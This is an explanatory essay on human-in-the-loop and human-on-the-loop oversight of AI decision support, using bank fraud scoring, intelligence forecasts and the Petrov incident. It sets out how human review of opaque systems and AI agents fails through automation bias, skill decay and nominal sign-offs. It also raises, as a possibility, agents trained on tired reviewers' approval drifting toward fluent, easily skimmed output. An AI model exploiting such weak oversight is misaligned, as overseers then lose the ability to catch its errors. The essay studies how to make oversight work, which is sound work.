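# Human-in-the-Loop and Human-on-the-Loop Oversight of AI Decision Support

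## What "in the loop", "on the loop" and "opaque" mean

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight are two ways to involve people in decisions made with a decision support system. Such a system flags, scores, ranks or recommends, while a person or an organisation takes the decision. Banks, hospitals, armed forces, intelligence services and public agencies all use these systems. A person in the loop has to contribute before any decision takes effect, for example by signing it off. A person on the loop doesn't have to act for the process to run, but can stop it, change it or override its result by replacing the system's output with a different decision. People are out of the loop when nobody approves or supervises the decisions while the system operates.

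A bank's fraud system shows the difference. The software scores each payment by comparing it with earlier ones, and flags it as possible fraud if the score passes a threshold. The bank can involve an analyst in several ways. It can require her approval before the software blocks a payment. It can let the software block flagged payments immediately while she watches the blocks on a screen and reverses any she thinks are mistaken. Or it can send her only monthly totals.

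The score is the same in every case. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on keeping prediction, recommendation, decision and execution separate, and the bank example shows why. A score of 92 out of 100 is a prediction, "block this payment" is a recommendation, the choice to block is a decision, and the refused transfer is its execution. When the software blocks payments by itself, the bank has in effect decided in advance to block payments that score above the threshold, and the software applies that rule. An AI agent goes further, carrying out a task over many steps and taking actions of its own along the way.

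### Where the terms come from

Engineers first met the problem in remote-controlled machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined underwater vehicles with arms and sensors that an operator controlled from a distance. Computers had become small and cheap enough to take over part of the job, but nobody could yet build a robot to do all of it. The compromise was supervisory control, in which the machine makes its own decisions for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and intervenes from time to time.

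Sheridan and Verplank divided the range from manual work to full automation into ten levels. A presentation at GSAW (2020), a workshop on satellite ground systems, summarizes the lower levels. At level 1 the human performs the entire task. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it also suggests one of them, and at level 4 it selects an action that the human may or may not perform. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human objects in time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in how much the human learns afterwards.

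The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of operators in supervisory jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The bank analyst who watches blocks go by on a screen has this kind of job.

The loop vocabulary became widely known through the debate on autonomous weapons. In its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), the US Air Force expected humans to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions, according to a passage quoted in the German trade paper Computerwoche. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, later sorted robotic weapons into three categories. Weapons with a human "in the loop" select targets and deliver force only on a human command, those with a human "on the loop" do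 so under an operator who can override them, and those with a human "out of the loop" need no human input.

Two days after that report came out, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its first public policy on autonomy in weapons, which used different terms for similar categories. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched "semi-autonomous" to in the loop, "human-supervised autonomous" to on the loop, and "autonomous" to out of the loop. The match is imperfect because the Pentagon's "autonomous" also covers supervised weapons. Human Rights Watch already recognized in 2012 that supervision could be nominal, and it classed a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to be effective. It also asked whether one operator in charge of a dozen such weapons could still exercise the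 "appropriate levels of human judgment" that the Directive called for.

### Gates and switches

"In the loop" is a spatial metaphor that people interpret in incompatible ways. Some writers apply it to an annotator who labels training examples for a learning system, others to a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose defining the person's role by what the person causes rather than where the person stands. On their definition, someone is in the loop of a decision process if no run of the process can produce an effective output without that person's contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. Someone is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, when nobody outside it intervenes, but that person could intervene to prevent, modify or override the output. They call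 this role corrective and compare it to a switch.

Baum and Laux's best argument for the change concerns the step between levels 5 and 6, whose wording they take from a revision of the scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves"; at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Baum and Laux see this as a change in the kind of control, not just one more increment of machine authority on a ten-point scale. At level 5 the computer cannot act until the human approves (a gate), whereas at level 6 it acts unless the human stops it in time (a switch).

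Suppose that the bank's system flags 100 payments in an hour and the analyst has time to examine 60. If every block needs her approval, the other 40 payments go through, including any fraudulent ones. If the system blocks flagged payments unless she vetoes the block, those 40 are refused, which harms any honest customers among them. Her skill, screen and workload are the same under both rules, but the rule determines what happens to the payments she doesn't examine, and therefore who is harmed.

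Under this definition, a mandatory sign-off puts a person in the loop however routine it is, so an analyst who approves every flag after a two-second glance is as much in the loop as one who telephones the customer. "In the loop" therefore describes a person's causal position, not the quality of their review. An analyst who watches and chooses not to intervene makes no causal difference to that payment, but Baum and Laux do not consider her watching pointless, since she would have stopped a faulty block if there had been one.

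A person's role also depends on which decision is meant. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver has a different role in each of these decisions. Similarly, a bank analyst who must approve each block is in the loop for blocks but has no role in the payments that the software never flags. A bank that advertises "a human in the loop" may be describing a small fraction of its system's decisions.

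Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of on-the-loop supervision by when they happen. Synchronous supervision takes place during operation, as when the analyst watches the screen and steps in. Asynchronous supervision takes place afterward, as when she reads last month's totals, sees too many complaints and has the threshold raised, which helps only later customers. Anticipatory supervision sets limits beforehand, such as a rule that the software may never block a salary payment by itself. These limits count as supervision rather than ordinary design only if they can still be revised in light of how the system behaves.

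Baum and Laux call a review synchronous if the reviewer can intervene before the decision takes effect, however long the review takes. If the bank holds all flagged payments overnight and an analyst reviews the batch before any block becomes final, her review is still synchronous. The analyst who reverses blocks is harder to classify. She corrects individual decisions, which asynchronous supervision on their account does not do, but a customer's card may already have been refused by the time she acts. This hardly matters when a decision is easy to undo, but when its effect is irreversible, only a veto beforehand gives control over the individual case.

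The analyst with the monthly totals is out of the loop for each payment. She is on the loop, asynchronously, for the process as a whole if she has the authority to change the threshold, but not if she merely files the totals. Baum and Laux expect limits set in advance to remain workable for AI agents that act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to watch, but this is still a conjecture, which they leave to later work to develop.

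A person's causal position does not show how she thinks, so Baum and Laux add a second dimension, whether she could have reached the same judgment by independent means. They call the relation complementary if she could, as when a judge weighs a risk score against the case file. They call it hybrid intelligence if she could not, as when a surgeon sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay. The distinction is a matter of degree. A fraud analyst may begin by checking customers' histories herself and, after some years with the software, find suspicious only what she has learned from it to find suspicious. She is then a weaker check on the process, even though her place in it has not changed.

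Overseeing an AI system can also be confused with using it to do a task. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks, and they judge its effectiveness by how much rarer and less severe harm becomes. They separate a task layer from an oversight layer, using a hospital as an example. The radiologists who review the software's flags on head scans and make the diagnosis are part of the task layer. The oversight layer includes the senior radiologist who audits those diagnoses and the safety officer who watches for declining accuracy. They divide oversight into real-time correction of single outputs, systemic review of patterns over many cases, and checks on compliance with rules and contracts.

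The two roles are harder to separate in a hospital than in theory. Gaube and colleagues illustrate real-time oversight with a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for one patient, which is hard to distinguish from her ordinary work. Baum and Laux acknowledge that one person often holds both roles, and they treat this as a design problem because someone who has to keep the process moving is badly placed to doubt it. Their main remedy is to put a second, independent person at the systemic or compliance level. In the bank, this would be an investigator who checks a sample of the blocks others approve but approves none herself. The distinction matters for the European Union's legal oversight duties, since a person whose click is necessary may satisfy a rule about human involvement without overseeing anything.

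### Opacity, explanation and audit

A system is opaque when the people relying on it cannot tell why it gave a particular output. Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), identifies three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy. The vendor of the fraud software may refuse to disclose how it works, to protect its business or to keep fraudsters from learning the rules. The second is lack of expertise, since an analyst who has the full code may be unable to read it. The third is the complexity of the model. A machine-learning system can combine hundreds of inputs in ways that no person would reason, and then even its builders may be unable to say why this payment scored 92.

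The remedies differ by source. A bank can address secrecy with a contract that gives it rights of inspection, and lack of expertise with training or new staff. Neither measure helps with complexity, which people usually have in mind when they call AI a black box. Yet complaints about black boxes are often about a vendor's refusal to answer questions.

Opacity makes it hard for a reviewer to evaluate an output, even when she understands what it means. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority, distinguishes between these two tasks. The analyst can quickly learn that scores run from 0 to 100 and that the bank treats 85 as high, but this doesn't tell her whether this payment deserved its 92. Barot observes that to propose a better number, the analyst would in most cases have to reproduce the inference that led to the score.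 If she sees only the number, she has no reasoning to check and must rely on her intuition or on a general habit of trust or doubt.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite available evidence against it, or to miss what the system did not flag. An analyst shows it when she approves a block on a payment that the customer's file explains, or when she overlooks an obvious fraud because the system did not flag it. Barot's review of the experiments also finds the opposite tendency, a refusal to follow algorithms even when they do better than people.

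An opaque system's behaviour can still be predictable. According to Barot, a developer can tell users the conditions of a model's training, its known limitations, its test results and the tasks it does badly, all without examining its internals. An analyst might know from such tests that the software wrongly flags travellers far more often than other customers, and check those cases with extra care, without knowing what in the model causes the error.

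Explainability is how well a system can present the reasons for an output in a form a person can use. The fraud software might display "first payment to this country" beside the score. That helps only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the output. If the score was based on the hour of the transaction, but the software displays the country because analysts find countries convincing, the explanation is plausible but false and leads the analyst to check the wrong thing.

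Auditability is how well someone can reconstruct and check a system's inputs, outputs and handling afterwards. Darapaneni and colleagues describe the required record as a chain from the source data through inference, recommendation and decision to the action and its effects. For a blocked payment, the chain would include the transaction data, the model version, the score, the threshold in force, the analyst's response and whether the payment proved fraudulent.

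A system can be explainable without being auditable, or auditable without being explainable. Software that prints a reason beside every score but keeps no records is explainable to some degree but impossible to audit. A model that nobody can interpret may still leave a complete log. An investigator can use that log to establish how many honest customers the model blocked last year and whether they came disproportionately from one district, but not why the model blocked them. Complexity reduces explainability but leaves auditability largely intact, while secrecy can destroy both.

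### The argument from opacity

A common argument is that because a system is opaque, a person must be in or on the loop. For the bank, the argument is roughly that nobody can tell why the software gave this payment a score of 92, so nobody can be confident from the score alone that it is right. Some scores will be wrong, and a person who looks at the payments will recognise at least some of the errors and stop them before they do harm. On this argument, the bank should therefore place a person at each decision or within reach of it.

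The argument depends on the claim that the person will recognise errors. Opacity supports the conclusion that a person should be kept close, but it also weakens that claim, because the analyst cannot see the reasons for the score any better than the bank can. Barot writes that procedures combining people and algorithms work only if the human decision-maker can fully assess the output. A defender of the argument can answer that the analyst does not need the model's reasons when she has evidence of her own, since she can ring the customer and ask. This is a good answer where such evidence exists and there is time to gather it, but it justifies her presence by what she knows that the system does not, rather than by the system's opacity. The argument also leaves "close" undefined. An approval before each block, a veto during operation and a limit set in advance all keep a person close in some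 sense, and the system's opacity gives no reason to prefer one of them to the others.

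## The case for a person at every decision

The argument from opacity is strongest in intelligence analysis, because the people who act on intelligence can seldom check it themselves. In *AI and expertise*, Martin (a counterintelligence analyst's pen name) writes that decision-makers delegate observation and interpretation to an intelligence service, since they cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect an enemy's missiles. A minister who reads an intelligence report therefore relies on the analyst who wrote it. If the analyst relied on a system that nobody can explain, the minister relies on that system too, perhaps without knowing it.

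Suppose a system reads satellite images, intercepted messages and press reports, and estimates an 85% probability that a certain brigade will cross a border within ten days. It gives no reasons. Those who want a person at every decision argue that this estimate should not reach a minister as a judgment until an analyst has adopted it as her own.

### The argument in steps

The argument starts with the system giving no reasons for its 85% figure. The figure may come from fuel trucks near the barracks, or from something unconnected with the army's plans, such as the time of year. If the analyst knew it came from the trucks, she could look at them. Without the reasons, the only support she has for the figure is the system's record on earlier cases.

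That record may be little help in judging this case. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from the UK government's defence laboratory, Dstl, distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle, such as where the enemy's tanks are, has a definite, checkable answer. A mystery, such as a country's foreign policy in ten years' time, depends on human behaviour, so analysts can only make predictions about it. A service can score a tank detector on thousands of images, but it has few border crossings to score a forecast on, and each differs from the last. Dstl's staff tried to measure by experiment how much AI helped analysts and found the results less useful than they had hoped. The armed forces had few people free for controlled tests, and usually nobody could tell what would have happened if a commander had decided differently. The guidance is older than today's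 models, but better models do not provide the missing outcomes needed to test them.

The record is an even weaker guide when an adversary is trying to deceive the system. A government that guesses what the system looks for can park fuel trucks where satellites will photograph them. High accuracy on past cases offers little protection, because the adversary chooses the new case to suit itself. Fraudsters also try to fool a bank's system, but the bank hears from its customers within weeks, while an intelligence service may discover the deception only after the crisis. The same trucks can fool an analyst, but she can at least ask who would want her to see them and look for preparations that are harder to fake.

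The argument so far gives reason to doubt the figure, but a service could act on that doubt by not using the system at all. Defenders of a person at every decision must therefore explain what that person adds. One answer is that the analyst may have evidence the system lacks, such as knowledge that the brigade exercises near the border every spring, or a human-source report too sensitive to enter into the system. Dstl observes that analysts often compare a system's answer with those from other sources, and so learn about the system as well as the world.

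The other answer is that the minister will want to ask how the service knows, how sure it is and what would change its assessment. An analyst who has made the judgment her own can reply to those questions. A minister given just a figure of 85% can only accept or ignore it.

### What the analytic standards demand

American intelligence agencies have written the minister's questions into a rule. Congress called for standards of analysis in 2004, after a faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, according to *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024). McMahon, a serving intelligence analyst, wrote the paper on a fellowship at Harvard. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the standards in 2007 and approved them again in 2015 and 2023, according to the agencies' page on the *IC Analytic Standards*.

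Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, free of political influence, timely and based on all available sources. Analysis must also meet nine standards of "tradecraft", the working methods of the profession. The brigade forecast would fail most of these nine standards if passed on unchanged.

Analysts must describe the sources and methods behind a judgment and what affects their credibility, including the age of the sources, possible bias and the chance of deception. If an AI system doesn't show the sources behind its output, the analyst cannot tell the minister whether it relies on one doubtful intercept or twenty good photographs.

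The forecast may satisfy one of the two parts of the standard on uncertainty. Analysts must express how likely an event is on a fixed scale, where "very likely" means 80 to 95%, and must separately explain their confidence in the basis for that judgment. ODNI does not allow analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. If events that the system rates at 85% have happened about 85% of the time, the analyst can write "very likely" with some justification. But her confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the evidence and on her understanding of the subject, and the 85% figure does not measure the evidence.

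She must also separate information, assumptions and judgments. McMahon illustrates this with a surveillance team's report on a suspected spy. The team saw the suspect drive through stop lights, go the wrong way down a one-way street and pull over. Calling this "evasive driving" is an interpretation, and a tool that returns only that phrase merges what the team saw with what it might mean. McMahon would require an AI tool to give the observed facts in the source's own words, cite whatever supports the interpretation, and revise the interpretation if a later report shows that somebody else was driving.

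Other standards require analysts to consider plausible alternatives, make a coherent argument that acknowledges contrary evidence, and explain any change from earlier judgments. The brigade may be on exercise, or its government may be bluffing, but the analyst cannot weigh either possibility using the forecast. If yesterday's figure was 60%, she also has to explain what new information or reasoning raised it, which she cannot do from the two numbers alone.

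The unexplained forecast might do well on accuracy. ODNI asks for the most accurate judgments possible and warns analysts against avoiding difficult ones for fear of being wrong. If the system forecast better than the analysts, a service that ignored it would have trouble meeting that standard. Critics of human approval can therefore cite the directive too.

It also leaves open whether a person has to supply the reasons. The standards apply to finished reports, and McMahon notes that they do not explicitly address the role of technology. A system that cited its sources and set out alternatives could meet much of the wording by itself. To close this gap, McMahon proposed adding to the directive that analysts using generative AI "must rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. In 2026, The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence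 but not the system around it* listed questions that still had to be resolved, including how much confidence should accompany machine-generated insights and how analysts should separate them from human judgment.

An analyst can meet these demands without learning why the system chose 85%. She can treat the figure as a lead, gather evidence about the brigade and build a case that would hold without the system. She can also accept the figure and then search for sources that agree with it. A reader of the finished report may be unable to tell which she did. The standards apply to the argument in the report, so an analyst who never seriously doubted the system can still satisfy them and sign off.

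Even reports written entirely by people usually leave out the alternatives the analyst considered and the biases she weighed in her sources, as The Cipher Brief's *After the intelligence cycle* notes. According to the article, well-designed AI tools should record these steps in a log that others can search and audit. Such a log would make the analyst's work easier to audit than most finished reports do, but it would not make the model explainable.

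### What agencies and officials say

Lakshmi Raman, speaking as the CIA's chief artificial intelligence officer, called it "critically important" to have a person judge the AI's output at the end of the process, above all when the AI is about to act, for example by blocking a network connection (GovCIO Media, *CIA's Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*). One of her reasons was that a model can answer the same question differently each time. This problem is separate from opacity, because a system could vary its answers and still show its reasons. The two problems make each other worse for an analyst who has to explain why a forecast moved from 60% to 85%, because the change may not reflect anything that happened in the world.

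Raman also spoke of people deciding how much oversight to apply, what risk to take and whether to continue. These decisions are about a whole process, and someone on the loop could make them without approving individual outputs. Her remarks support human control at several points, not only before each decision.

Dstl treats opacity as a practical problem because analysts trust a system less when they cannot see how it reached its answer, and the distrust slows their work. AI may cut the time a decision takes from weeks to minutes, but people then use some of the time saved to work out why it gave that answer. Dstl considers this time useful because it leads to better decisions. Some analysts told its researchers that working with certain systems felt like babysitting a narrow-minded genius. Dstl advises making systems as transparent as possible and trying them with real users on messy problems,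 which is a different remedy from requiring a signature.

The CIA has meanwhile moved towards more automation. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) relays an announcement by the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, who also expected "AI co-workers" in all of its analytic platforms within two years. Ellis stressed that people would still make the important decisions, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. These statements are compatible because a report written without humans can still need a person's approval, though neither article says whether this one did. "Important" can also be read narrowly, so the decision to publish a routine report may not count until a minister acts on it.

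The planned assistants will draft assessments and help to verify findings. An analyst who uses one assistant for both tasks has a weaker check than one who verifies the draft from other sources. Pressure to accept that weakness comes from the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes him as saying "We simply can’t afford to wait for a risk-free approach". In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, goes further and warns that without change the intelligence agencies risk becoming obsolete before they notice.

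### Why Petrov's doubt was useful

Defenders of human approval often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel on duty at the command centre of a satellite early-warning system on 26 September 1983. The computers reported a missile launched from the United States, and then four more. Petrov correctly judged the warning false. Investigators later traced it to a satellite, Cosmos 1382, which had registered sunlight on high clouds as missiles.

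Petrov told the Washington Post of a "funny feeling" in his gut, in an account that the National Security Archive holds. He could also give reasons for it. According to the website Russia Matters, superiors had told him many times that an American attack would be massive, but his screens showed only five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives this as his main reason and adds that he distrusted the satellite technology. Ground-based radar, which was more reliable, showed nothing unusual.

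He still didn't know that sunlight had set off the alarm, but he didn't need to, because his reasons for doubting the alarm came from outside the satellite system. An explanation might not have helped him. "Bright flashes over a missile field" would have accurately described what the satellite detected, but it would have fitted an attack as well as a reflection.

The radar could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon, some minutes after launch, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence at first and became stronger as time passed. The small number of missiles was evidence from the start, but only if the Americans would not open a war with a small strike. If they had done so, Petrov would have seen the same five missiles and reached the wrong conclusion. By his own account, he could not relax until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles would already have landed. He made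 a reasonable judgment under uncertainty, but the case does not show how often other officers would have judged as well.

Petrov's position was closer to an analyst's than people usually suppose. He had to decide whether to tell his superiors that an attack was under way, but he had no power to launch anything. The reasons he gave later would fit the American standards quite well. They include a source (his briefings), an assumption (that an attack would be massive), an alternative explanation (a fault in the system) and an indicator that could change the judgment (the radar).

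### When the conclusion follows

Petrov's case suggests that a system's opacity is a good reason for requiring human approval only if the person has evidence that does not come from the system, enough time to use it, and the authority to act on it.

Analysts can easily lose independent evidence without noticing. An analyst may believe she has checked the brigade forecast against three other reports when the same software translated, selected or summarised all three. Their agreement then adds little support for the forecast, since one error could affect all of them. McMahon warns that analysts may not know when or how an AI tool contributed to the findings they work from. Once AI assistants are part of every platform, a service that wants its analysts to be an independent check will have to deliberately keep some sources out of the assistants' reach.

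Time varies more than the other two. With ten days' warning of a border crossing, an analyst can spend a morning on the evidence and perhaps request a new satellite image. The Cipher Brief reports that machine-generated correlations now arrive in seconds, while coordinating between agencies, checking sources and getting approval can still take hours or days. Managers who see that gap will be tempted to shorten the review. If they leave the analyst only enough time to read the figure and sign, the review will delay the forecast without testing it.

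Petrov had authority only in the sense that nobody stopped him. He paused despite protocol and pressure to act quickly, according to *The Man Who Saved the World*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks. A service cannot sensibly plan on its officers breaking the rules at the right moment. American analysts can take complaints about bias or political pressure to a confidential ombuds office at ODNI. This may protect an analyst who refuses to sign, but it works too slowly to settle a dispute while a warning is still current.

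Defenders of human approval of every decision have replies when one of these conditions fails. If the analyst has no evidence of her own, they can say she should withhold judgment and pass the forecast on as an unverified lead, so that collectors go and look at the brigade. The drawback is serious where the system is most valuable, because a pattern that no person could have found may also be one that no person can confirm. A defender can accept that drawback where a false report might help start a war.

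If time is short, the defender can reply that nothing happens by default until someone approves. This is a strong reply for an irreversible act such as a missile launch, but a much weaker one for a warning. If the missiles had been real, Petrov's silence would have deprived his superiors of the minutes they needed, and an invasion forecast doesn't help the minister while it waits in a queue. The defender does better to let the warning through, labelled as unconfirmed by an analyst. This concedes that a person should have to approve the response, but not the release of the information.

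Lack of authority is the easiest gap to fix, since the organisation can write a rule that lets analysts refuse and protects those who do. Some defenders add that a signature is useful even from someone who cannot detect the errors, because it establishes who is accountable for the decision. This argument applies equally whether or not people understand the system.

These replies preserve the case for human approval by changing what it requires. A service that follows them cannot make up for an opaque forecast by having someone sign it. Before the service treats the 85% as a judgment, it has to confirm that an analyst could have found grounds to reject it. If no analyst could, the service has to use the forecast only as a lead or not use it at all.

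## The case that human approval is not control

An intelligence service that follows this advice must find out whether its analyst could have rejected the forecast. Critics of human approval argue that she usually could not have. Reviewers are usually appointed because the system is opaque, but that opacity also prevents them from telling sound outputs from unsound ones.

Some critics conclude from this only that review often fails. Others say it fails unless the organisation designs the work around what people can do. The strongest claim is that review makes things worse, because people trust a flawed system more when they believe someone is checking it. A bank whose analysts miss many errors could still keep them for the ones they catch, but that would not justify keeping them if their presence led the bank to use worse software.

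### An impossible task

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working. The computer takes more factors into account and works faster, so the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator's judgement is a poor standard. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

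*Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article by Langer, Baum and Laux, describes a hypothetical system, DocBot, that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. A doctor who overrides DocBot whenever she disagrees will be right 80% of the time, which is worse than DocBot alone. To improve on DocBot, she must correct more errors than she introduces. If she corrects five of its 10 errors in every 100 cases, she must overturn fewer than five of its 90 correct diagnoses, or fewer than one in 18. If DocBot were right 99% of the time and she still corrected half its errors, she would have to overturn fewer than about one correct diagnosis in 200. The more accurate the system, the more selective a reviewer must be to add anything, and an opaque system gives her little information for deciding when to override it.

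A reviewer may not notice that she is choosing badly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, participants were often highly confident while missing defects that gave no visible sign. A reviewer who sees that something is wrong may still be unable to say what. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people judged a coding agent only by its visible output. The agent never fully completed a task, because many different internal faults could produce the same visible result and people's feedback could not identify the cause.

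Defenders can reply that the DocBot arithmetic counts all errors equally. If wrongly accepting a diagnosis could kill a patient, while wrongly rejecting it only leads to another test, a doctor who rejects many sound diagnoses may still be worth having. She may also have evidence that DocBot lacks, as Petrov had his briefings and the radar.

Defenders of human oversight can also say that oversight that often fails may still sometimes work. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably oversee algorithms, but he cited an exception in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most of the research is either theory or controlled studies of artificial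 checking tasks. Much of it is therefore a weak guide to real workplaces, which makes the critics' estimates of failure less certain but also leaves defenders without good evidence of success.

### What monitoring does to skill

Bainbridge's other ironies concern how operators' skills decline over time. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few smooth actions, but physical skills fade without use, so after years of monitoring he may be a beginner again. He takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual. His knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the first monitors were relying on skills they had learned as manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. A fraud analyst who spent ten years telephoning customers before the software arrived is in the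 same position as those first monitors.

Automation also takes away the operator's awareness of the current situation. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who monitors an automated process and suddenly has to step in has no such preparation. They also can't make up for it by watching more carefully, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

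Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply these ironies to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve one step after another stop paying close attention. They also get less practice in looking for evidence and considering alternatives, the skills they need to catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that did not exist in Bainbridge's plants, because developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads fluently, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next review worse. This mechanism is plausible, but they present it only as a possibility.

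The direct evidence of lost skill is thin. The best-known study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), followed experienced doctors after the introduction of AI assistance for colonoscopy. In procedures without AI, their rate of finding adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly. *Brainrot* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers, in which those who had AI help understood code less well and were worse at debugging.

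Both studies concern people who used AI to do their own work. Mitchell and colleagues treat the user and the overseer as the same person, because the people who run agents usually also have to supervise them. Their conclusion therefore applies best to an analyst who spends all day approving the software's flags. An independent investigator who works through a sample of cases herself may keep her skills.

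*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes the loss of an existing skill as visible in performance assessments and, in principle, straightforward to reverse by restoring practice. Defenders can cite this in reply, but a hospital will detect the loss only if it tests its doctors without the system, and a beginner who never had the skill needs training from the start.

### Repairing the review

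If review fails because of how organisations arrange it, its defenders can argue that a bad reviewer is a reason to fix the review process. Mitchell and colleagues agree, and most of their proposals aim to fix it.

Some repairs deliberately add steps to the review. The analyst records her own view of a payment before the score appears, or answers a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before she approves a block. To protect their attention and skill, reviewers take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Bainbridge had similarly suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if managers would not accept that. Mitchell and colleagues would also keep reviewers separate from anyone who benefits from an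 approval, and remove targets that reward speed.

The evidence on friction is mixed. Green cited experiments in which people did better after making their own preliminary decision. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, summarises a less encouraging trial, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps. Forming a view first did not improve performance. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, physicians who formed a view first scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The trial was small, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed more abruptly than most systems do in practice. Even so, a bank that adds friction should test whether it helps.

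Mitchell and colleagues propose ways to monitor human reviewers. A bank can check whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or plant known errors and count how many its analysts catch. Planted errors must be rare or clearly separate from the system's real record, because Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would destroy operators' trust in it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well on the measure without reviewing more carefully. An analyst who knows her manager tracks review times can leave a case open while she does something else.

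Repairs also use up time the system was meant to save. Suppose the bank's analyst can examine 60 of the 100 payments flagged in an hour, and recording her own view first makes each review take 50% longer. She now examines 40, and the default rule settles the other 60. The bank can hire more analysts, flag fewer payments or accept that more of them go unexamined. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely intervene. She also thought that some failures happen too fast for a person to correct. She wrote that the plant should not be built if a reliable automatic response to such a failure was impossible and the consequences were unacceptable.

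Critics and defenders can agree on most of these repairs, but they disagree about what an organisation may claim before it has shown that the repairs work. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. It recommends explicit tests of whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection they need. A defender who accepts those tests can no longer assume that a required signature is by itself a safeguard.

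### Trust that nobody has earned

Green uses a survey of 41 policy documents on government algorithms to argue that human review can make things worse. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. An agency can avoid the restrictions on solely automated decisions by adding an official who approves everything. Green argues that the other policies also give false comfort, because they let agencies justify adopting doubtful systems by pointing to a safeguard that probably doesn't work. These policies also shift blame towards the official who approves the decision.

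One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green sees a contradiction, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any. He thinks the court should have asked whether the software was good enough and whether it had any place in sentencing. Austria's public employment service similarly praised its algorithm's objectivity and precision, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics pointed to its limitations.

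The public may have the same unearned trust. Langer, Baum and Laux report in In-Mind that people feel more comfortable with AI in high-risk settings when a human is involved. Patients may assume that the doctor can explain DocBot's diagnosis or change it, even if she can do neither. This research supports the claim about trust, but not yet the claim that review makes outcomes worse. That claim needs evidence that organisations adopt worse systems, or check them less, because a reviewer is present. Green makes a reasonable case from policies and examples, but he does not measure the effect.

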